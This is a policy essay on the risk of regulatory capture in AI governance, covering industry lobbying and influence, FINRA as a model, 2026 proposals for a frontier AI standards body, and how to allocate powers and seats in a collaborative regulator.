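Government testing doesn't necessarily solve this. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, cite a 2025 report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, often does not publish its results or disclose whether companies acted on them. The institute gives security and intellectual property as its reasons. Without that disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a company fixed the problems testers found, even if officials are well informed.

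Status affects whom officials believe, even when they have heard from everyone. According to one interviewee, executives who oppose regulation describe critics from outside industry as outdated and present "the builders" as the people who understand AI. Newspapers can reinforce this impression. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis in which representatives of technology companies supplied 67 per cent of the quotations in New York Times coverage and civil society supplied 6 per cent. Engineers learn what a system can do by building it, but this gives them no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept.

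### Money, jobs and legal demands

AI interests now fund election groups with opposing aims. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg have backed super PACs, which are US political funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Birhane and colleagues put the pledges in the tens of millions of dollars, to support what the backers call industry-friendly policies. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

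Opposing donors don't offset each other's influence as opposing advisers can, because a politician learns from a donation only the political risk of taking a position, while an adviser who disagrees gives officials a fact or an argument to check. Both sides' money also comes from the AI industry and its investors, so a politician could hear from both and still hear little from people with no stake in an AI company.

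People who move between government and industry also tie the two together. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral, and lobbied for an exemption in the AI Act that would have helped it. Birhane and colleagues counted ten prominent cases of such moves in the articles they studied: six in the United States, three in the United Kingdom and one in France. In four of them, an official still held a stake in a company while in office. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected more such moves once AI laws take effect, because the people who wrote the rules will be valuable to the companies that have to follow them. Companies would have just as much reason to hire the staff of a new collaborative body.

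Companies can also burden their critics with legal demands. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small nonprofit Encode, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to the door with a subpoena from OpenAI, a legal demand for documents. The subpoena covered Encode's private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had supported. Several other nonprofits critical of OpenAI described similar demands. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode.

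Litigants are entitled to seek evidence, and an outsider can't easily tell a real search for it from an attempt to intimidate. The burden on a small organisation is the same either way. A large company can pay lawyers for years, whereas a group with a handful of staff may have to stop its policy work to answer one demand. Before deciding whether to join a collaborative body, a civil society organisation will want to know who could later obtain its notes and messages, and who would pay for its lawyer.

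Birhane and colleagues tried to count how often routes like these appear. They defined 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, but the total is weak evidence of how common each mechanism is. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles that researchers had collected for their coverage of regulation and capture, but in only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Two people coded each article. Before discussing their disagreements, they had chosen identical mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

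Many of the mechanisms also fall short of regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. For example, a company can hype a product or complain about unfair rules without changing any policy. The study is more useful on a tactic that Wei and colleagues cover only briefly, in which companies break existing law or stretch its meaning and leave regulators to catch up. A collaborative body that discusses only future rules can do nothing about this.

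### What companies put in writing

Most of these routes leave little public record. Written comments on government proposals are an exception, and Tran and colleagues used them to see whether companies dominate the evidence that US agencies receive. They studied 40 proposals and requests for information, all of which had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These proposals and requests drew 13,698 comments, which the researchers cut to 2,664 by removing near-copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

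A language model then extracted the citations. It found 81 to 90 per cent of the citation passages, depending on the type, in a test on 101 documents that the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers compared groups of commenters, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organisations and between proposals. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table gives the other groups' rates as multiples of the business rate.

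| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from business.

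In Tran and colleagues' model, doubling a comment's length is associated with about 2.4 times as many citations, so a company can make up the difference by writing twice as much. Trade associations also cite law and government documents much more heavily than companies do. The researchers suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their trade associations make the legal case.

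The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no reliable difference between the groups. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 made 55 per cent of the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). Those 38 included nine universities, six trade associations, civil society groups and businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of the papers were preprints, which had not been through peer review, compared with 49 per cent for civil society and 39 per cent for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

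Citation counts are a poor measure of quality, and they don't show whether a source supports the claim or whether an official read it. Websites were the most common type of source, but the researchers don't know how many were technical reports and how many were blog posts. They also left out supplementary attachments, which sometimes included research papers. "Business" means any firm that commented, so the figures don't separate frontier AI developers from other firms.

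Tran and colleagues could not measure commenters' influence because many of the proposals have not led to any regulation. Earlier studies that they cite found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final US rules. A company that cites four sources might therefore still get the rule it wants, even when a university cites ten.

Tran and colleagues find little sign that companies control officials' information through public comments alone. If companies dominate AI policy in Washington, they probably do it mainly through routes that leave less of a record. A collaborative body therefore has reason to require members to make their important arguments in writing, where civil society and universities do comparatively well, and to make few decisions in unrecorded meetings.

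### Who captures whom

Writers who consider capture a danger disagree about what a captured AI policy would look like. Some expect strict rules that protect large companies from competition. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Metcalf (2025) argues in the journal *AI & Society* that AI safety regulation is especially vulnerable to capture because powerful incumbents can exploit it for economic or political advantage. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* explains that rules could protect large companies without any company intending it, if compliance is so expensive that only large laboratories can afford it.

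The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies an old theory about alcohol laws to AI. Baptists supported bans on Sunday sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold illegal alcohol, quietly profited from them. In the AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists. *Law Proofing the Future* concludes that governments should pass few new technology laws and rely on general ones, such as those against fraud and negligence.

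There is little direct evidence that AI companies have pursued such rules. Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model already cost a billion dollars. Another said that developers weren't seeking protection because their products weren't yet commercially successful, a reason that no longer applies. A former congressional staffer described a more plausible strategy: a large company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory. The company then pays almost nothing extra to comply, while its competitors have to catch up.

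Yew and Judge worry that safety work will help companies avoid binding rules. A company promises to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached some dangerous capability. The promise is reassuring only if the tests are rigorous. But when lawmakers propose binding requirements, companies answer that the science of testing is too young. Anthropic said of a 2024 California bill, SB 1047, that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then work on improving the tests, which gives the voluntary promises more authority, while lawmakers keep waiting for better science before they pass binding rules.

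The two claims are compatible, since a test can be good enough to guide a company's precautions but too crude to justify a fine. Yew and Judge don't argue that the tests are useless. Officials can't easily tell a company that sincerely thinks a law is premature from one that never wants a law, because both will call it premature. A collaborative body can ask both kinds of company to specify in advance what a test would have to achieve before they would accept a legal requirement. If a company can't name any such result, officials have a reason to discount its objection.

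SB 1047 is some evidence for this view. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts that the bill would have imposed basic documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models, and that large parts of the industry fought it. One might expect companies hoping to use safety law against smaller rivals to welcome such a bill. But the bill is a weak test of that theory, because a law that applies only to the largest companies burdens their smaller rivals little.

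In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that the debate pays too much attention to AI companies. Ball observes that in recent decades technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. But advanced AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies, and a central regulator would give them all a single place to lobby. They might ask it to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball instead proposes competing private bodies that the government authorises and oversees.

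The government can also misuse a regulator. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that officials with enough power over AI laboratories could force them to cooperate with intelligence services or punish those out of political favour. Adding more companies or professions to a board would not prevent this.

Ball's argument is plausible but mostly a forecast. It also depends on whose interest a restriction serves. A rule that a doctor must check an AI diagnosis might protect doctors' incomes, patients or both, and only evidence about errors could show which. The figures on lobbyists don't help answer this, because they count both hospital groups and AI developers as industry.

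With better records, researchers could tell which of these theories fits the evidence. For each proposed rule, they would need to collect the successive drafts, find out who asked for each change, and track what happened after the rule took effect.

| What to record | Rules protect large AI companies | Safety work replaces binding rules | Other interests sway the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions on a binding proposal | Large developers support it and small ones object | Large developers ask for delay or voluntary measures | Professions and other industries ask for limits on AI |
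| Changes between drafts | Costly duties extend to smaller firms | Duties become optional, vague or later | New limits apply where AI competes with existing work |
| Results | Fewer new developers enter | Companies' practices barely change | Adoption slows in the protected fields |

These signs would not prove capture, which also requires evidence of public harm and intent, but they would show which theory fits a particular rule. Public positions are the least reliable sign because many companies say something different in private. Accusations of capture can also be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues point out that some of the loudest accusations have come from companies and investors that stood to gain from weaker rules.

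On present evidence, weak or missing rules look like a more immediate danger in the United States than excessive ones. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared them more, and the fight over SB 1047 fits that fear. The leaked Anthropic bill fits it only partly, because a company that wanted no binding law probably wouldn't have drafted one. But the draft was weaker than the main bill before Congress and would have overridden state laws, so it could still have left the public with less protection.

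The way companies influence a law may change as it develops. They might resist it until it seems inevitable, then try to make it match what they already do, and other industries might start lobbying once a regulator exists. A body that advises on whether to legislate should therefore set a date by which the government will decide, so that nobody can gain by prolonging the study. When the body starts advising on the details of the law, it needs to include smaller developers who can say what compliance would cost them. Ball points out that even a threshold meant for the largest models will cover smaller firms as the technology gets cheaper, so the body should review the threshold about once a year.

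## Choosing the body's powers

Companies gain more from influencing a collaborative body when it has stronger powers. If they win over an advisory board, officials can still reject its advice, but officials can't easily ignore a body whose approval the law requires before a model's release. Stronger powers are also more useful to the government, because a body that can only advise can't stop a dangerous release by itself.

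Whatever powers the government hands over, it needs to keep a backstop, meaning a legal power it can use if the body fails or companies don't cooperate.

### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | What the government gains | What it gives up | Backstop it must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Expertise it lacks | Time, and some freedom to disagree in public | The decision itself, and staff able to make it |
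| Write voluntary standards | Detailed technical rules without a new law | The first draft of any later law | Power to make a stricter standard compulsory |
| Test models | Evidence about particular models | First-hand knowledge, if only the body runs the tests | A right to see raw results and repeat the tests |
| Certify models | A ready-made decision on each release | Control over who may enter the market | Power to change the standard, suspend a certificate and hear appeals |
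| Punish breaches | Enforcement it doesn't have to staff | The choice of which cases to pursue | Power to review penalties and prosecute the same breach |

An advisory role has the smallest downside, though a minister who wants to avoid a decision can always say that the board is still studying the issue. Voluntary standards have a bigger downside than they appear to, because lawmakers who later want a binding rule will probably start from the text that companies already follow.

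If only the body's staff can examine models, officials will depend on one more adviser whose claims nobody can check. Officials need enough engineers of their own to repeat at least some of its tests.

Certification gives the body decisions to make, and it can wrongly pass a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. Usually only wrongful refusals lead to appeals, because the refused company has a reason to complain and the lawyers to pursue an appeal. A government that wants to catch wrongly certified models needs to let others, including civil society organisations, challenge certificates too.

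A penalty deters a breach only if its expected cost to the company exceeds what the company expects to gain. Suppose delaying a release to fix a fault costs a company $200 million, and the body would catch one in four companies that skipped the fix. The fine would have to exceed $800 million to deter the breach. A private body funded by its members' fees will rarely impose one that large.

The table ranks the powers by legal strength, which can differ from practical effect. If insurers and large customers all demand a voluntary certificate, refusing to certify a model may keep it off the market more effectively than a small fine would.

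Backstops also need intermediate steps. Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed tripartism, recommend a pyramid of sanctions that starts with persuasion and rises through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to the loss of a licence. Most firms comply at the lower levels because they know the regulator can escalate. A government whose only sanction is a ban will hesitate to use it for a minor breach, and companies will know that.

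In June 2026, the United States used a measure near the top of such a pyramid, with few milder ones available. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

### Voluntary pledges without a credible threat

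How much companies will accept voluntarily depends heavily on what they expect to happen if they refuse. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million, and the company thinks the law has a 60 per cent chance of passing. If a voluntary agreement would prevent the law, the company expects to gain by signing any agreement that costs it less than $60 million. If it sees no chance of a law, it will agree only to what helps its reputation or what it already planned to do.

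England's Public Health Responsibility Deal came close to the second situation. The Department of Health launched it in March 2011 as an alternative to legislation. Groups that included companies and health organisations drew up pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, such as printing calorie counts on menus or cutting the salt in bread. Each organisation chose which pledges to sign and reported on its own progress once a year, and companies that missed a pledge faced no penalty.

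Six health groups, including the Royal College of Physicians, the British Medical Association and Alcohol Concern, refused to sign the alcohol pledges at the start. They complained that the pledges were not specific or measurable and that ministers had not said what they would do if the pledges failed. In July 2013, after the government had shelved a minimum price for alcohol and delayed plain packaging for cigarettes, Cancer Research UK, the Faculty of Public Health and the UK Health Forum also left. The walkouts removed many of the members most likely to press companies to do more. The scheme petered out in 2015.

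The Department of Health paid the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine for an independent evaluation, which examined what companies would have done without the deal. In *Has a Public–Private Partnership Resulted in Action on Healthier Diets in England?*, Knai and colleagues (2015) judged that 37 per cent of the actions companies reported under the food pledges were clearly under way regardless of the deal, and another 37 per cent possibly were. That leaves about a quarter that the deal might have caused. The pledges also left out some of the most effective measures, such as changes to prices and limits on marketing. Many progress reports gave too little detail for the researchers to tell what a company had done.

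Salt allows a rough comparison, because England had a different voluntary scheme before 2011. The Food Standards Agency, an independent public body, set salt targets for each kind of food, monitored them and could point to regulation as the alternative. *Quantifying the Impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on Salt Intake, Cardiovascular Disease and Gastric Cancer Burdens* (Laverty and colleagues, 2019) found that the yearly fall in average daily salt intake slowed from 0.20 grams in 2003 to 2010 to 0.11 grams afterwards for men, and from 0.12 grams to 0.07 grams for women.

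Companies may have made the easiest cuts first, which would have slowed later progress under any scheme. The government also weakened the monitoring and the threat at about the same time, so the figures can't separate their effects. But both schemes were voluntary, so the comparison is a reason to look at monitoring and threats before blaming voluntariness. *Voluntary Agreements between Government and Business* (Bryden and colleagues, 2013) reviewed research on such agreements and similarly concluded that some of the most effective had substantial disincentives for staying out and sanctions for non-compliance.

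### How FINRA works

Most plans for an American AI standards body copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). The firms it regulates fund it.

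FINRA can do all this because of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. The arrangement has four parts:

1. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business.
2. FINRA proposes its rules to the SEC, which generally publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.
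3. FINRA examines firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.
4. The SEC inspects FINRA and can also prosecute a broker directly if FINRA does nothing.

FINRA therefore holds four of the five powers in the table in some form: it writes rules, examines firms, licenses people and punishes breaches. Congress and the SEC back each of these powers. Calling FINRA "self-regulation" hides how much of its authority comes from a public agency that can overrule it.

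FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its income or expertise. An AI body with three or four large members could hardly do the same.

### The 2026 plan for a US standards body

On 14 July 2026 the DeepMind chief Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on the United States to create a standards body modelled on FINRA. Companies would pay most of the cost and the federal government would oversee the work. Most board members would be independent experts, alongside people from industry, government and open-source AI (models that anyone can download).

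At first, developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. The US government's voluntary access framework has the same limit. The body would test for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States, whatever its country of origin. According to Axios, the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

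The plan begins with testing and moves to certification. It would also let the body set the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). This power matters because a company can avoid a strict test if the definition leaves its model out. A government that accepts the rest of the plan would still do well to approve the definition itself.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, like Hassabis, supported outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous. The three differed on who should hold that authority. Amodei preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with its own power to block unsafe models.

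Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a proposal for such a body under the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was considering it. Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the companies that make the most advanced models, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had lost momentum.

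Accounts of the reason for the delay differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both could be true, since Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

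On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards and decide who was qualified to audit a laboratory.

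The working group had still not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, already did some of this testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for it and wanted to add tests of their own.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July plan | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
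|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | Membership rules undecided |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Independent majority | Companies discussing candidates for the top posts |
| Checks | Examines firms | Tests models before release | Supports outside testing; may also test |
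| Consequence of failing | Fine, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no US release | No enforcement powers set out |

Hassabis kept most of what makes FINRA effective but postponed the compulsory part. The September version dropped the government supervisor and left the rest open. Without a supervisor or penalties, it resembles a trade association's standards programme more than FINRA. It could still be useful, since common rules for reporting incidents would let officials compare companies, but a company that disliked a result could leave.

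On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Statements like this weaken a voluntary scheme because they give companies reason to think a law is unlikely even if they do little.

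### The case for an industry body

Supporters emphasise speed. Hassabis wanted the body to be working within months, ideally before the end of 2026, and Congress rarely creates an agency that fast. The idea also suited an administration that opposed licensing AI. David Sacks, formerly its leading AI adviser, thought a self-regulatory body would be better than direct government regulation of frontier models.

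The second argument is about expertise and pay. Hassabis wrote that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract world-class technical talent and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. Government salaries make it hard to hire people whom AI companies also want. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former or current specialists in AI policy, agree in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that people able to test frontier models properly are the scarcest resource, and that most of them now work in the private sector.

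CAISI's troubles support both arguments. The administration replaced its first choice of director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. A private body might better protect its staff from fights between departments.

But these arguments support independence from the civil service pay scale more than they support industry control. The SEC itself pays more than ordinary agencies and recovers its budget through fees on securities trades. Congress could let an AI agency do the same. And if CAISI is too weak to test models, it is probably also too weak to supervise a private body that tests them, so it would need to be rebuilt either way.

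Speed is the supporters' best argument. A voluntary body that begins testing in a few months might find a serious problem years before an agency could start work. A government could accept it as a temporary arrangement while it hires staff and drafts a law, as long as the arrangement isn't used as a reason not to pass the law.

### The case against it

Critics of the plan often point to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers who pay for it over the investors it is meant to protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

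Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". In the first year FINRA labelled no firms, while SLCG counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises firms that litigate over securities, so it has some interest in finding lax enforcement, and it relied on public records instead of FINRA's files. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because it comes from someone who ran the system. If FINRA is too lenient even under SEC supervision, an unsupervised body will probably be more lenient.

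Other critics object to voluntary participation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted that there were practical reasons to start that way, but asked for a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* also accepts the offer on the condition that it is made enforceable.

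Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories it competes with of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the guardrails and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Open-source developers have a similar worry, because the working group expected to leave them and Meta out of the first evaluations, but their models might later have to meet the same standards, which others would have written.

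Cohere competes with the three founders, so Gomez has a stake in the argument too. Still, agreements between competitors to hold back products are suspect under antitrust law, whatever their purpose. The SEC's supervision gives financial self-regulators some protection from antitrust claims. A private authority that organised a slowdown without government supervision could lack that protection, and its members, fearing a lawsuit, might avoid the most useful step they could take together. Government oversight would therefore help the companies as well as the public.

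The public has had little part in this. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and argues that a few executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions in private. The poll suggests that an industry body without any federal oversight would have trouble winning public trust, though it doesn't show that the public would reject one with strong oversight. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be wary too, since they would be accepting a company-funded American body as a judge of international standards.

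Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless consider a FINRA-style body under the SEC a reasonable starting point. They would have separate organisations write safety standards, build test equipment and evaluate models, each with its own funding. They argue that an organisation which both writes and applies a standard can conceal a weak test by reporting a good result. Separating the two tasks would let outsiders compare the result with what the standard was supposed to measure. It would also limit the damage if companies captured one organisation.

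Testing frontier models raises two problems that FINRA has never faced. First, a test can produce dangerous information, such as a working method for attacking a computer network, and a body with early access to every laboratory's models would be an obvious target for spies. Second, the science of testing is unsettled, and a developer may change a model a week after it is certified. A private body with the power to certify would need to say which changes require a new test, and the government would need the power to suspend a certificate when new evidence appeared.

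### Constitutional limits on private regulators

American courts limit how much public power Congress can give a private organisation. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices for a federal agency to approve or reject. A private body can therefore help the government regulate if a public authority stays in charge.

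FINRA recently tested this limit when it tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC could review it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that this was unconstitutional. The court let FINRA continue its case but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had run out.

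An AI body with the power to certify models would face the same difficulty whenever it refused one. Because a model may be outdated within months, a refusal could harm a company as much as expulsion harms a broker, and a year-long review would be of little use. Congress could require a federal agency to confirm or overturn each refusal within, say, two weeks. The agency would then need its own testers, since otherwise it could base its decision only on the body's report.

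An executive order can't solve this constitutional problem, because it can use only powers that Congress has already granted, and the SEC's authority over self-regulators concerns securities. The Standards Authority avoids the problem as long as it stays private and voluntary, but the problem returns if a law makes its certificate compulsory. Lawmakers who expect to pass such a law would save time by including federal review from the start.

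### Regulatory markets

A FINRA-style body has a monopoly, so a company can't go elsewhere if it is slow and the government can't easily replace it if it is lax. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It has four steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
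2. It licenses several private regulators that show they can achieve the outcome by methods of their own.
3. Every company in the industry has to buy the services of one of them and obey its rules.
4. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose companies fall short.

Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Officials would still need to know how to recognise the result, but they would no longer need to know how to regulate each technology. Ball's plan for competing private bodies has a similar structure.

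Companies would prefer the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on government licensing of regulators to stop them from competing on leniency, and this works if officials can see when outcomes get worse. It might work well for common harms. If companies under one regulator leak personal data three times as often as those under another, officials will see it in the figures within a year or so.

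A regulator's record is much harder to judge when disasters are rare. Suppose the government will accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000. A careful regulator keeps to that limit, while a careless one lets the chance rise to 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99 per cent under the careful regulator and about 90 per cent (0.99 to the power of 10) under the careless one, so officials would most likely see no catastrophe in either case. They would need about 300 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one under the careless regulator.

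The government would therefore have to judge regulators by substitutes such as test results, security breaches and near misses. Measuring these takes much of the technical knowledge that the market was supposed to make unnecessary. These regulators would also have few clients, because few companies build frontier AI. If five companies shared three regulators, losing one client could ruin a regulator, so each company would have considerable power over the regulator it hired.

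Regulatory markets look better suited to the many businesses that use AI than to the few that build frontier models. For frontier models, the government could still license several testing organisations, but assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose. That would keep some competition over methods without rewarding testers for leniency.

### Moving from voluntary to compulsory

A voluntary body can acquire real powers, but it can take decades, as it did in the American electricity industry. The North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry organisation founded in 1968, wrote voluntary standards for keeping power grids stable. In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards. In 2005 Congress passed a law that let a federal agency approve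 such standards and make them binding. The first binding standards took effect in June 2007.

The industry's engineers still draft the standards, and the organisation can fine a company that breaks them, but the federal agency approves them and can review the fines. The earlier voluntary work was useful because it gave the agency standards to start from. But it took a disaster to make them compulsory, and the change was not complete until almost four years later.

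Hassabis's plan sets no date for the same change, which depends on the tests proving "effective and robust". Companies that dislike the tests can always say they haven't met that standard. A government joining such a body could set the terms in advance. For example, it could introduce a bill at the start that makes testing compulsory after 18 months unless officials certify that every frontier developer has submitted its models and fixed the serious problems testers found. Companies would then have a reason to make the voluntary stage work.

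## Choosing members and giving civil society real weight

Members of a collaborative body have little effect without staff, even if the seats are divided equally between companies, civil society and academics. Designers usually start by dividing the seats, and an equal division is easy to announce and check.

State insurance regulators in the United States draft model rules together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. In 2009 Birny Birnbaum, one of the association's consumer representatives, complained that companies paid more than a thousand people to press the industry's view at and between its meetings (PropertyCasualty360, 2009). Consumers had a handful of representatives, most of them volunteers. Their whole budget was $120,000, which Birnbaum said was less than the salary of one industry lobbyist. Adding a few more volunteers would have made the membership look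 more balanced but changed little else.

### Three ways to arrange the seats

One way to reduce fights over membership is to make the body very large. NIST did this with its AI safety consortium. Organisations had 75 days, from November 2023 to January 2024, to send a letter of interest, and more than 600 did. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* reported more than 200 members at launch, including AI developers, large users, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. Membership later passed 280, still fewer than half of the applicants. Each member had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory) and work with NIST staff on subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities.

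The consortium's results are hard to find. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, last updated in March 2025, lists nine areas of work and a first in-person meeting in December 2024, but no finished guideline or test. In March 2025, according to Wired, NIST sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and added a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". The institute that housed the consortium became CAISI three months later. Members could contribute to the agenda, but the government set it and could change it. A large consortium works well for pooling test methods, because even an unknown laboratory may contribute a good idea. It works poorly for settling disputes, because a rights group with one seat among 280 can't make anyone answer its objection.

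The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, separates writing from commenting. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, and none listed a frontier AI developer as their employer (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Comments on a draft came from a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, senior researchers, 30 organisations listed as civil society, and 18 listed as industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers used comments where they thought it appropriate and had full discretion over the content.

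Companies could therefore correct mistakes about their own systems without controlling the text. Civil society formally had the same limited role, though five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the report also had someone on the writing team. The arrangement works partly because the report makes no policy recommendations. A body that has to recommend a testing rule must weigh evidence and also choose between interests, and expert authors have no special authority to make that choice.

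The EU's AI Act puts interest groups and scientists in separate bodies. The advisory forum includes industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia, and its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The European Commission appoints most members, but the act gives permanent seats to the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and to the three European standards organisations. The standards organisations rely heavily on company engineers, so their seats may tilt the forum towards industry even if the appointed seats are balanced.

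The experts on the scientific panel must be independent of AI providers. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 for up to 60 places. The panel can send the EU's AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. This gives the scientists more power than the forum, which can only give opinions and recommendations.

| | Large consortium (NIST) | Expert authors (International AI Safety Report) | Separate bodies (EU AI Act) |
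|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Applicants that NIST selects and that sign a research agreement | Researchers write; organisations review | Interests in one body, independent scientists in the other |
| What civil society can do | Join technical work | Comment on a draft | Advise, but not issue an alert |
| Best use | Collecting test methods | Summarising evidence | Keeping facts apart from bargaining |
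| Main weakness | No one has to settle a dispute | Writers can set comments aside | Interest groups may never see the scientists' evidence |

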